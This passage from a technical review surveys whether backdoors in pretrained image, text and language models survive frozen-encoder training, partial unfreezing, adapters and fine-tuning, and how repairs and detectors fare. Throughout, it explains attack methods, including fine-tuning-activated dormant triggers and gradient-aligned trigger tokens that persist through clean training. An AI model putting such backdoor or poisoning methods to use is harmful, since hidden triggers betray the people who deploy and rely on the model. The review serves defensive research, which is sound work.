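| Trigger magnitude | What the user trained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
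|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Head only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| 50 | Whole model | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| 100 | Head only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 | Whole model | 84.5% | 71.7% |

After subtracting the baseline, 96% of the attack's effect remained at magnitude 50 and 81% at magnitude 100. For BadEncoder on STL10, the same calculation gives about 3%. The 2.2-point drop at magnitude 50 is too small to mean much, because another experiment by Li and colleagues, with apparently similar settings, gave an ASR of only 36% at that magnitude. The 14.6-point drop at magnitude 100 is more likely to be real. CTRL was also much weaker in Zhang and colleagues' head-only tests, where its ASR never exceeded 44.90%, so its strength depends on details of the pretraining.

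The way CTRL forms its backdoor may help it resist fine-tuning. If the encoder detects the pattern with some of the same weights that it uses to recognise trucks, training on clean trucks may maintain those weights, and the triggered features will tend to move with the trucks. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary supervised classifier on the same kind of poisoned images. It gave triggered images the target label every time, but their features formed a separate cluster from those of the clean images in that class. With SimCLR, the two groups overlapped. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BadEncoder also places triggered images close to the target class, and its backdoor disappeared.

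The experiments differ in other ways that could matter just as much. The CTRL encoder stayed on its pretraining dataset, while BadEncoder's moved from CIFAR10 to STL10, and Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that larger changes in the data speed up forgetting. The amount of training may also have been small. By default, Li, Pang and colleagues trained their classifiers on 50 images per class for 20 epochs with a batch size of 512. For CIFAR10, that is 500 images, which fit in one batch per epoch, so there were only 20 updates. They also used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. The encoder must have changed somewhat, since accuracy rose by more than three points, but longer training on a different task might have removed the backdoor.

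The experiments that transferred CTRL to different datasets trained only the head and were not repeated with full fine-tuning. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR100, the CIFAR10 classifier was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% accurate on triggered ones. When the new task had no class for the attacker's target, "truck", the classifier tended to label triggered images "bus", "pickup truck" or "train".

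### Unfreezing one layer at a time

The effect of partial unfreezing depends on which layers the user trains. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed the Latent attack around a chosen layer, K. The attacker first computes a trigger pattern that makes any image's features at layer K resemble those of the target class, then adjusts the network's weights to bring the two sets of features closer. If the user freezes the first K layers, this match survives however she trains the rest.

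The layers up to K therefore act as a frozen encoder, and the later layers act as the head. Unfreezing only the later layers is partial unfreezing by the usual definition, but for this backdoor it has the same effect as training a deeper head.

Yao and colleagues tested partial unfreezing on face recognition with a 16-layer network. The attacker had 45 photographs of the target person and placed the backdoor at layer 14, and the user's task was to recognise 65 people. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when the user trained only layer 16 or layers 15 and 16, but fell to 0% when the user also trained any layer before layer 14. Guessing evenly among 65 people would give about 1.5%, so the targeted attack had failed completely, although the ASR doesn't measure whether the trigger still caused other mistakes. The drop is consistent with a test of the same attack by Jin and colleagues, who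 measured a flip rate of 1.89% after full fine-tuning.

In this experiment, training more layers on the same small dataset made the user safer but reduced accuracy. The user also doesn't know K, and the attacker can make it likely that layer K is frozen by recommending in the release notes how many layers to freeze. However, the earliest layer at which Yao and colleagues could make the attack work well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer after it, depending on the task. They attribute this limit to the very large number of features in earlier layers, and suspect that an attacker with more data and computing power could overcome it.

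Two of their other tasks, recognising handwritten digits and identifying people by their irises, test linear probing directly because the user trained only a new final layer on frozen features. The ASR was 96.6% for digits and 100% for irises, where the attacker had three images of the target person's iris. Both tests favoured the attacker, because the target images came from the same dataset as the user's. When the attacker cropped five iris images from photographs found online, the ASR was still 90.8% on a task with eight volunteers.

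### Adapters, and an attack that fine-tuning switches on

In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested four attacks on CLIP with a vision transformer as the image encoder. The user adapted the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), using 16 labelled images per class. In the harder of two settings, the attacker prepared the backdoor on ImageNet and the user trained on a different dataset. BadCLIP is an existing attack designed for models like CLIP, and the last column shows Li and colleagues' own attack. Each cell gives the ASR before and after the user's training.

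| User's dataset | BadNets | Blended | BadCLIP | Dormant Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.16% → 4.49% | 99.96% → 28.72% | 98.52% → 98.13% | 0.13% → 99.16% |
| Flowers102 | 99.51% → 20.58% | 99.89% → 32.89% | 99.96% → 85.25% | 0.11% → 99.19% |
| Food101 | 99.83% → 40.15% | 98.75% → 44.80% | 99.21% → 89.62% | 0.61% → 99.63% |
| OxfordPets | 99.40% → 56.98% | 99.02% → 86.15% | 98.84% → 91.18% | 0.12% → 99.58% |
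| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.92% → 63.58% | 99.18% → 64.57% | 99.89% → 74.21% | 0.24% → 99.67% |

The same adaptation method nearly eliminated the BadNets backdoor on Caltech101 but left most of it on SUN397. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the similarity between the attacker's and user's images may help explain it. In their other setting, the attacker prepared the backdoor on half of a dataset's classes and the user trained on the other half, so their images were much more alike. BadNets kept a higher ASR in that setting on all five datasets, including 78.52% on Caltech101, and Blended did on four. This agrees with the finding that backdoors fade faster when the new data differ more from the old.

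Dormant Backdoor behaves in the opposite way because the attacker trains it to work after an update. The attacker simulates several steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet, θ_i = θ_{i−1} − α·∇L(θ_{i−1}), where α is now a learning rate, and calculates how the final weights depend on the starting ones. The attacker then adjusts the starting weights and the trigger to minimise

L(triggered images, target label; θ′) + 1.5·L(clean images, correct labels; θ′) + 15·KL

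where θ′ are the weights after the simulated training. The KL term measures the difference between the backdoored and clean models' predictions before any fine-tuning. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255.

The KL term seems to keep the backdoor inactive before fine-tuning, since the ASR at that stage was 99.21% without it. This is surprising because Li and colleagues define the term only on clean images, so it doesn't directly limit how the model treats triggered ones. They also say the attacker knows nothing about the user's task, but they target the first class of each dataset and don't explain how an attacker who has only ImageNet could do that. The exact figures deserve caution until someone repeats the experiment.

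They also compared ways of adapting the model, on Caltech101 in the easier setting. The ASR after training was 99.52% with LoRA, 98.95% when training only the normalisation layers, 96.50% with full fine-tuning, 95.93% when training only the bias terms, and 94.14% with prompt tuning, which trains extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They tested the older attacks only with LoRA. An earlier paper, *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019), also claims that its backdoor is hard to remove even when the user fine-tunes the whole model.

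None of these tests trained only a new head on fixed image features. Head-only training may not be safe against Dormant Backdoor, even though it keeps the encoder in the state where the trigger had almost no effect. That low ASR was measured with the original classifier, and a new head could label the same features differently. The prompt-tuning result is a reason for concern. In CLIP, users often add the trainable prompts to the captions, which changes the classifier's weights for each label and leaves the image features unchanged. If Li and colleagues did this, their 94.14% is close to a result for a new linear head on frozen features. If they added the prompts to the image encoder, it is only weak evidence about head-only training.

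### How much the number of trained weights explains

The table lists the main vision results by what the user trains. The tasks and amounts of training differ, so the safest comparisons are between rows for the same attack.

| What the user trains | Attack | User's task | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New final layer only | Latent | Digits / irises | 96.6% / 100% |
| Multilayer head only | BadEncoder | STL10 | 99.8% |
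| Multilayer head only | CTRL, magnitude 50 / 100 | CIFAR10 | 67.3% / 86.3% |
| Last two of 16 layers | Latent, at layer 14 | Faces | 100% |
| Layers before the fourteenth as well | Latent, at layer 14 | Faces | 0% |
| Low-rank adapters and head | BadNets | Five datasets | 4.49–63.58% |
| Low-rank adapters and head | Blended | Five datasets | 28.72–86.15% |
| Low-rank adapters and head | BadCLIP | Five datasets | 74.21–98.13% |
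| Low-rank adapters and head | Dormant Backdoor | Five datasets | 99.16–99.67% |
| Every weight | BadEncoder, one epoch | STL10 | 12.7% |
| Every weight | BadNets, 20 epochs | CIFAR10 | About 20% |
| Every weight | CTRL, magnitude 50 / 100 | CIFAR10 | 65.1% / 71.7% |
| Every weight | Dormant Backdoor | Caltech101 | 96.50% |

Latent, BadEncoder and CTRL are the only attacks here with results for both a frozen and an unfrozen trigger pathway. Each had a lower ASR when the user trained the pathway's weights, so unfreezing more of the encoder tends to weaken a backdoor that the attacker didn't prepare for fine-tuning. The drops ranged from 2.2 to 100 percentage points.

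The number of trained weights is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Low-rank adapters train only a small set of added parameters, yet they reduced the success rate of BadNets to 4.49% on Caltech101, while training every weight left that of CTRL at 65.1%. In the face-recognition test, training the last two layers had no effect on the backdoor, although fully connected layers like these hold a large share of such a network's weights. A user who unfreezes part of an encoder can't tell from the share of weights trained whether they include the trigger pathway. Even full fine-tuning may leave the backdoor working if the learning rate is low or the user's images closely resemble the pretraining data.

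## What is known about text encoders?

Freezing a text encoder preserves the trigger's features for the same reason as in vision, but researchers have tested this less directly because most text experiments retrain every weight. After full retraining, some backdoors still control the model's output on nearly every triggered text, while others work on some tasks but not others.

### How a BERT encoder feeds a classifier

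BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a special token called CLS at the start. Each token begins as a vector from a lookup table called the embedding table, and the standard model updates these vectors in 12 layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights, called attention scores, depend on the vectors themselves. CLS doesn't stand for any word, so its vector after the last layer can summarise the whole text.

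Shen and colleagues write the classifier as G(T₀), where T₀ is the encoder's final vector for the CLS token and G is the head. With a linear head, the label scores are W·T₀ + b, so T₀ replaces the image features φ(x) in the earlier equations. For two labels, the user trains 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters, while the encoder has about 110 million. Training only the head doesn't change the T₀ that the released encoder produces for "I love the uw movie", where "uw" is a trigger. Common BERT code also passes T₀ through a small pooling layer before the head, but training that layer doesn't change T₀ either.

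A frozen BERT is less likely to change by accident than many image encoders. It uses layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation from each token's own vector and stores no running averages, so the drift described for batch normalisation can't occur. Dropout still adds noise if the user leaves the encoder in training mode.

Truncation can remove a trigger from text, just as cropping can remove a trigger patch from an image. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and standard code cuts off the rest, including any trigger in it. An attacker who writes the text can avoid this by putting the trigger near the beginning.

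Some users average the final vectors of all tokens instead of taking T₀. Shen and colleagues adapted their attack to this case, and on Amazon reviews two triggers needed a mean of 1.29 and 1.00 insertions to change the label. Shen and colleagues also built a single encoder with two triggers, one for the average and one for CLS, which needed 1.41 and 1.68 insertions respectively. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which method the user will choose.

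### What the attacker ties the trigger to

The main text attacks differ in what the attacker trains the trigger to produce, and this affects what a new head would receive.

| Attack | What the trigger produces | What the attacker must know about the task |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A label in a dataset similar to the user's | The kind of task |
| NeuBA | A fixed output vector for each trigger | Nothing |
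| Shen and colleagues' attack | A fixed output vector for each trigger | Nothing |
| BadPre | Wrong predictions for hidden words | Nothing |

RIPPLES (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) was an early attempt to make a BERT backdoor survive fine-tuning. According to Shen and colleagues, the attacker poisons a labelled dataset related to the user's task and replaces the trigger's entry in the embedding table with a handcrafted vector suited to that task. This resembles an imitation attack in vision. If the trigger acts like a strongly negative word in film reviews, a new sentiment head will probably treat it as negative too. The effect on a spam filter is much harder to predict because it has no label for negative sentiment.

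NeuBA and the attack by Shen and colleagues use no labels. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences against such backdoors, reports that NeuBA uses orthogonal vectors, whereas Shen and colleagues use the patterns of 1 and −1 described earlier.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes an untargeted attack that corrupts the task BERT learns from, which is to fill in hidden words. The attacker inserts a rare word such as "cf" into a sentence and replaces the correct answer with a random word. Random words damaged downstream tasks more than antonyms did.

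BadPre gives the attacker no direct control over T₀. If the random answers come from the same distribution for every sentence, the training loss is lowest when the encoder predicts that distribution regardless of the text. This could make the encoder's vectors at the hidden positions similar across triggered texts. But the loss for hidden words doesn't act directly on the CLS vector, so it doesn't force T₀ towards one point, and a new head might give different triggered texts different labels.

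Chen and colleagues report performance drops of up to 100% across ten types of downstream task. They argue that fine-tuning won't erase the backdoor because the user has no triggered examples. This is true of a frozen encoder, but not always when the user trains the encoder's weights.

### Evidence about frozen text encoders

Shen and colleagues regard retraining only the top layers as impractical for text, because users normally retrain everything. They tested how their backdoor depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, the number of epochs, the trigger's length and meaning, and how the attacker planted it. None of these tests kept any encoder layers frozen. The main experiments in *Patronus* also fine-tuned the encoder, and in BadPre's procedure the user adds a head and then fine-tunes the model.

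Measurements on encoders at release still count as evidence for the frozen case. Zhao and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of output vectors from a clean BERT and a backdoored one:

| Pair of texts | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two texts with a trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| An ordinary text and a version with a trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Adding the trigger hardly changed a text's vector in the clean model. In the backdoored model, it produced nearly the same vector for every text, and that vector had almost nothing in common with the text's original one.

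In one BERT with six of Shen and colleagues' triggers, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity between texts with the same trigger of at least 0.9998 for five triggers and 0.9992 for the sixth. Similarity this high suggests that most heads would give all texts with the same trigger one label. The attacker's vector has 768 entries of 1 or −1, so its length is √768, or about 27.7. Two vectors of that length with a similarity of 0.9998 are √(2 × 768 × 0.0002), or about 0.55, apart, which puts a typical triggered text about 0.4 from the centre of its group.

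The margin condition requires the nearest decision boundary to be further from the centre than the triggered texts are. A boundary through the origin in a random direction is typically about 1 unit from the attacker's vector, so the condition would often hold. Even a closer boundary might split few texts, because most of their scatter across 768 dimensions is parallel to the boundary. This is only a rough estimate, because a trained head isn't random and its offsets move the boundary.

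Sentence-embedding models are a natural place to look for head-only results, since many users store the models' vectors and train a small classifier on them. Zhao and colleagues planted Shen and colleagues' backdoor in one such model, bge-large-en-v1.5. The ASR was 100% on SST-2 (film-review sentences), compared with 5.29% for a clean encoder, and 86.84% on AGNews (news topics), compared with 3.72%. However, they don't describe the encoder as frozen, and their standard procedure fine-tunes it.

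A frozen encoder can also carry a weak trigger, meaning one that must be inserted many times to change a label. Shen and colleagues planted the same nine triggers in five encoders and varied how many times each trigger appeared in a poisoned training text. After fine-tuning, changing a label took 1.16 insertions on average when the poisoned texts had three copies of the trigger, and 10.09 when they had nine. They suspect that the encoder learned to respond only to repeated triggers. If so, freezing the encoder would preserve both the backdoor and the need for repeated insertions.

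### Survival when the user retrains everything

Shen and colleagues argue that ASR is a poor measure for text, because it depends on how many copies of the trigger the experimenter inserts. One copy may do nothing in a long email, and many copies may flip any short message. They instead report the smallest number of insertions that changes the label to the one the trigger produces. They trained five RIPPLES encoders and five of their own on SST-2, then fine-tuned them on several datasets:

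| User's dataset | Average text length | RIPPLES | Shen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 99 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 299 | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| Twitter (abusive messages) | 37 | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| Enron (spam) | 327 | 9.30 | 5.02 |
| Lingspam (spam) | 884 | 8.85 | 6.17 |

RIPPLES worked perfectly on the dataset used to plant it but needed more copies of the trigger on other sentiment datasets with longer texts. Twitter texts were short, but the task was different and RIPPLES needed over six copies, as we would expect from a trigger that the attacker tied to a sentiment label. These copies made up about 17% of the message, and that much nonsense might change some predictions even without a backdoor. Shen and colleagues don't report how many insertions a clean encoder would need.

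Both attacks worked less well on spam. Truncation may partly explain this for Lingspam. If its average length of 884 is measured in tokens, random insertion would put roughly four in ten triggers beyond BERT's input limit. But an attacker could compensate with about 1.7 insertions on average, far fewer than the 6.17 that Shen and colleagues' own attack needed.

Shen and colleagues compared their attack with NeuBA by putting one trigger at the beginning of each text. Their six triggers had an average attack success rate of 78.3%, compared with 31.0% for the NeuBA model released by its authors. On average, their attack needed 2.12 insertions to change a label, while NeuBA needed 5.81.

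The six triggers in the NeuBA average differed widely. One had an ASR of 98.7%, while the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%. In a NeuBA model that Shen and colleagues trained without BERT's mask token, the trigger that had reached 98.7% had an ASR of only 0.8%, and one that had failed in the released model reached 95.4%. The choice of trigger symbol therefore can't explain why some survived. An attacker needs only one surviving trigger that produces a useful label, so the best trigger's ASR may matter more than the average.

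### How the amount and content of clean data matter

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored BERT on 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers stayed about as effective until the fine-tuning set reached 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same data had much less effect. Over 25 epochs, most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off. They explain that extra epochs add no new information once the model has converged.

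The trigger's meaning also mattered. Another experiment used ordinary words as triggers in a different encoder, which was then fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The trigger "bad" needed 14.8 insertions and "great" needed 8.40, while the neutral word "can" needed only 2.13. Fine-tuning for sentiment is likely to change how the encoder processes sentiment words, so it can weaken their trigger pathways without any triggered examples. This is only a tendency, since "disappointed" needed just 2.58 insertions, and the words' ordinary meanings could also help or hinder the backdoor.

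A trigger word's frequency in the clean data poorly predicted how many insertions were needed to change the label. The word "the" occurred 40,124 times in 8,000 reviews, about five times per review, yet two more copies were usually enough. "Useful" occurred only 128 times and needed 3.46 insertions on average.

### Newer measurements, and resetting the last layers

Zhao and colleagues planted NeuBA and two versions of Shen and colleagues' attack in BERT, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on nine tasks. They also tested re-initialisation, in which the user gives the last layer, the pooling layer or both new starting weights before fine-tuning. They don't say which of these options produced their results. The table gives the ASR for a clean BERT, NeuBA and POR-1, the version of Shen and colleagues' attack with similar neighbouring vectors.

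| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | NeuBA after reset | POR-1 | POR-1 after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.02% | 75.92% | 39.65% | 100.00% | 98.95% |
| IMDB | 9.25% | 11.15% | 10.61% | 99.53% | 92.87% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 30.90% | 87.89% | 96.74% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Twitter | 7.36% | 26.85% | 13.70% | 98.28% | 83.59% |
| Enron | 0.39% | 31.46% | 13.80% | 58.55% | 71.06% |
| Lingspam | 4.12% | 40.88% | 28.35% | 98.45% | 79.37% |
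| SST-5 (five sentiment levels) | 25.29% | 74.46% | 74.67% | 100.00% | 91.89% |
| AGNews | 5.62% | 34.75% | 19.12% | 78.02% | 77.61% |
| Yelp (five sentiment levels) | 12.13% | 23.80% | 18.78% | 80.07% | 83.08% |

NeuBA raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 68 percentage points on SST-2 but by only 2 on IMDB, although both tasks are about the sentiment of film reviews. IMDB's texts are much longer, which could dilute the trigger, but length alone can't explain the difference because POR-1 still reached an ASR of 99.53% on IMDB. On OLID, almost a third of triggered texts got the target label even with a clean encoder, so NeuBA's ASR of about 88% was a rise of about 57 points.

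Resetting layers was unreliable. It roughly halved NeuBA's ASR on SST-2 and Twitter but raised it by almost 9 points on OLID. The average over the nine tasks fell from 45% to 35% for NeuBA and from 90% to 86% for POR-1. Testing on a single dataset could therefore mislead a user about whether resetting works.

Resetting the encoder's last layer can fail, possibly because the layers below it already give CLS nearly the same vector for every triggered text. If they do, a new last layer will probably turn those vectors into another tight group. The group will no longer lie at the point the attacker chose, but the new head will still have to give it some label. Shen and colleagues saw signs of this in the second-to-last layer of a backdoored BERT model, where the CLS vector was much more similar to the trigger's tokens than in a clean model.

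The new results also conflict with the finding that half a million reviews are enough to remove the backdoor. The Yelp training set in *Patronus* has 585,000 reviews, but after fine-tuning, the ASR was still 80.07% for POR-1 and 95.43% for POR-2, whose vectors lie further apart. Zhao and colleagues planted the backdoor with three copies of the trigger per text, while Shen and colleagues normally used five, which their own tests found to be less effective. The studies also used different datasets and measures. A large training set may therefore weaken a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to remove it.

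These figures need independent confirmation because the results table in *Patronus* repeats several values exactly across different attacks for two other defences, which suggests copying errors.

### Which layers hold the backdoor

Training only part of a text encoder could remove a backdoor or miss it, depending on which part contains it. Shen and colleagues looked for the backdoor in one attack by swapping parts between a clean BERT and a backdoored one. With clean embeddings and backdoored layers, the output for triggered texts matched that of the full backdoored model (cosine similarity 1.00). With backdoored embeddings and clean layers, the output was close to that of a clean model (0.97). The backdoor in this attack is therefore in the layers, and replacing the embedding table wouldn't remove it. The RIPPLES attack also changes the embedding table, so the same test might give a different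 result there.

The attention scores for "I love the uw movie" show that the backdoor's pathway can extend through most of the encoder. BERT splits "uw" into "u" and "w". In the first three layers, "u" attends strongly to "w", and in layers seven to twelve, CLS attends strongly to "u". "u" alone never produced the attacker's vector, however many copies Shen and colleagues inserted. A user who unfreezes only the last few layers would train the part of the pathway that leads to CLS but leave the part that recognises "uw" unchanged. We can't tell from one example sentence whether this would break the backdoor, and Shen and colleagues didn't test it.

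Attackers can also prepare for users who unfreeze part of the encoder. Layerwise weight poisoning, a 2021 attack, trains the backdoor into each layer of the encoder instead of only at its output. Zhao and colleagues list it among the attacks designed to survive fine-tuning. If the user trains only later layers, an early layer could keep its own response to the trigger. The Latent attack on face recognition survived in a similar way when users trained only the last layers.

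There is a separate literature on text backdoors under adapters and prompt tuning. LMSanitator defends users who tune prompts, and Obliviate defends users who train a small set of parameters. The experiments by Shen, Zhao and their colleagues don't compare adapters or prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on the same backdoored encoder, so their survival rates don't show whether adapters would leave more of the backdoor in place.

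### Generative models without a new head

A generative language model can classify a review by writing "positive" or "negative", so the user can keep the original output layer instead of training a new head. In that case, as with BadBone in vision, the attacker knows the output layer in advance and can train the trigger to produce particular words. The backdoor still has to survive changes to the weights.

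In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) designed P-Trojan, an attack meant to persist through continual fine-tuning. The trigger makes the model answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead of classifying a review. A clean model would rarely give this answer, so the baseline attack success rate is probably close to zero.

P-Trojan chooses trigger tokens for which clean training also helps the backdoor. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on triggered ones. A small step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·g_c, which changes the backdoor loss by approximately

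−η·g_b·g_c

If the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and clean training also lowers the backdoor loss. The attacker therefore searches for tokens that maximise the cosine similarity between the gradients, then trains the model on triggered and clean examples. To keep the search manageable, Cui and colleagues compare gradients with respect to the last layer's token vectors instead of all the weights.

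The measured similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens. After fine-tuning on clean SST-2 examples, P-Trojan's ASR stayed at 100%, while the ordinary trigger's fell from 100% to 70%. The formula alone doesn't explain that drop, because a similarity of 0.20 is positive and should have helped the backdoor slightly. The formula describes only a small first step, and the gradients can change during training.

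Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with three other attacks on three small models. BadNets uses rare tokens, BadNet-CE chooses tokens that minimise the backdoor loss, and BadEdit changes the weights directly. Each cell gives the ASR at release and after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data.

| Model | BadNets | BadNet-CE | BadEdit | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 69% → 48% | 100% → 100% |
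| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 53% → 54% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 49% → 53% | 100% → 100% |

These ASRs are all whole percentages, which suggests that each test used only about 100 prompts. The large differences are still clear, but a measured ASR of 100% doesn't rule out a true failure rate of a few percent.

The user then fine-tuned the models on code (MBPP) and mathematics problems (GSM8K), with some SST-2 examples mixed in. P-Trojan's ASR stayed at 99% or 100% on all three models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Cui and colleagues compared this procedure with two alternatives:

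| Training on code and mathematics | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| All weights, with SST-2 examples mixed in | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

Freezing some weights kept the attack success rate at 100%, while training all of them on the new tasks removed about a third of the backdoor's effect. But freezing may not fully explain the difference. Mixing in SST-2 examples also kept the rate at 100%, and in both cases the model remained better at SST-2. The backdoor seems to depend on the same abilities as the original task, as the attack was designed to ensure. The partly frozen model also learned much less about writing code, so its weights may have changed less in ways that affect the backdoor. Cui and colleagues describe the method, FREEZE,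 only as partial parameter freezing and don't say which layers it keeps fixed, so the comparison can't show where the backdoor is.

A user can also turn a generative model into an encoder by adding a classification head, and the attacker then faces the same uncertainty about labels as with BERT. Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). After fine-tuning, the NeuBA backdoor had an attack success rate of 95.31% on Twitter and 95.84% on Yelp, compared with 26.85% and 23.80% on BERT. The same type of backdoor can therefore survive much better in one pretrained model than in another, so a low success rate on BERT is weak evidence that the rate will be low on a different encoder.

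## What can a user do without retraining the whole encoder?

Training a new head can disable a backdoor if the encoder places triggered images away from the target class, but not if it places them among that class's clean images. In the second case, the user has to change some of the encoder's weights or detect triggered images at inference time.

### A new head as a repair

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested linear probing as a repair for backdoored classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under each of four data-poisoning attacks, then retrained only the final linear layer on clean images. The result depended on the poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker had altered. At rates of 10% or more, linear probing lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for every attack and reduced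 accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At 1% and 0.5%, it had almost no effect.

The table compares linear probing with other repairs at these two low rates, averaged over the four attacks.

| What the user trains | Head at the start | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Head only | Old, apparently | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Whole network | Old | 92.61% | 74.36% |
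| Whole network | New, random | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Encoder only | New, random and fixed | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how separable the clean and triggered features are. They plotted the features for the Blended attack in two dimensions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed their own cluster, separate from the target class's clean images. At 1%, the two groups overlapped. A plausible reason is that forming a separate cluster for only a few poisoned images does little to reduce the training loss.

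For example, suppose there are two labels, the target A and another label B. Clean A images have features (3, 0, 1) and clean B images have (0, 3, 1). The old head has weights (2, −2, 1) for A and the opposite weights for B, so a large third feature pushes the prediction towards A. If a new head's weights start at zero and it is trained on equal numbers of clean A and B images, its weight on the third feature stays at zero because that feature is the same for both classes. Its weights might be (2, −2, 0) for A and the opposite for B.

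| Triggered B image | Features | Old head: logit of A minus logit of B | New head: logit of A minus logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate cluster | (0, 2, 5) | 2, so A | −8, so B |
| Among the clean A images | (2.5, 0.5, 1) | 10, so A | 8, so A |

The new head repairs the first case because nothing in the clean data connects the third feature with A, but it can't repair the second without also mislabelling clean A images.

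In the experiments, training seems to have continued from the old head. The success at high poisoning rates is therefore a little surprising, since weights along a direction absent from clean features should keep their old values, including the link to the target class. The triggered features probably weren't orthogonal to the clean ones, even though they formed a separate cluster. ResNet-18's features are averages of non-negative numbers, so two images have orthogonal features only if they have no active feature in common. Clean training can therefore change the weights the trigger depends on, though slowly, because a head that already classifies clean images well receives only small gradients. The high learning rates that Min and colleagues used for linear probing (0.3 to 0.7) may have sped this up.

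### From the same task to a new one

These classifiers kept the same task before and after the repair. The attacker had trained the encoder and the head together on labelled images, and that head already linked the trigger to a label. Someone who downloads an encoder has no old head and has to train a new one anyway, so she already gets the benefit of a fresh head.

The geometry of the example carries over to BadEncoder and NeuBA. BadEncoder's triggered images imitate a reference input, so they correspond to the second row, where a new head can't help. NeuBA's fixed vectors are closer to the first row, so a new head may lower the ASR, though not necessarily by restoring the correct label. Min and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered images, so their results don't show whether the correct label was restored or the ASR fell for another reason.

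Resetting the head and then training the whole model is also unreliable, as was resetting the last layers of text encoders. On GTSRB, BadNets still had an ASR of 100% after this procedure at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Fixing a random new head and training only the encoder lowered the ASR to 0.94%, because training had to change the encoder's features to fit the new head. But the Blended attack still had an ASR of 81.93% with the same method.

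Feature shift tuning, the repair that Min and colleagues propose, forces the features to move further. It starts with a random head and trains the whole network to minimise

L + α·(w·w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where L is the ordinary loss on clean images, w holds the new head's weights and w_old the old ones. The second term is smallest when the new weights point away from the old ones. The encoder must then rearrange its features to keep classifying clean images correctly, and this tends to separate the triggered images from the target class. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 87.81% to 0.52%, and accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%.

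The user doesn't need to know the trigger, and ten epochs on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images were enough. But she needs the compromised head and enough memory to train the whole encoder, which rules the method out for many people who freeze encoders. She could train a head on her own data and use it as w_old, but this would be a new method and would need its own tests.

Min and colleagues also tested feature shift tuning against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix triggered and clean features. The tuning lowered the attack's ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10. This is a demanding test of the separability explanation, but the attack was designed to evade defences that look for separate clusters, not to withstand feature shift tuning.

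### Why checks on the finished classifier can miss the backdoor

Many backdoor detectors examine a complete classifier, so a user might train the classification head first and then run one of them. Jia and colleagues tried this with classifiers built on BadEncoder's CIFAR10 encoder, and the detectors failed to detect the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for a small pattern that would make the classifier assign images to that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the classifier gets a high anomaly index, and a value above 2 counts as a backdoor. Classifiers built on BadEncoder's backdoored encoders scored 1.940 for GTSRB, 1.340 for SVHN and 1.251 for STL10, so none was flagged. The GTSRB score was close to the threshold, but without scores for classifiers built on clean encoders, it is hard to know whether a lower threshold would have detected the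 backdoors or only raised false alarms. BadEncoder's trigger is fairly large, which may help it avoid a test that looks for unusually small patterns.

The second detector, MNTD, is a classifier that predicts whether other classifiers are backdoored. Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers as its training data, then tested it on ten classifiers built on a clean encoder and ten built on a backdoored one. They repeated the training 50 times. The average accuracy was 0.5, the same as guessing, and the standard deviation was zero, as would happen if each version of MNTD gave all 20 classifiers the same label.

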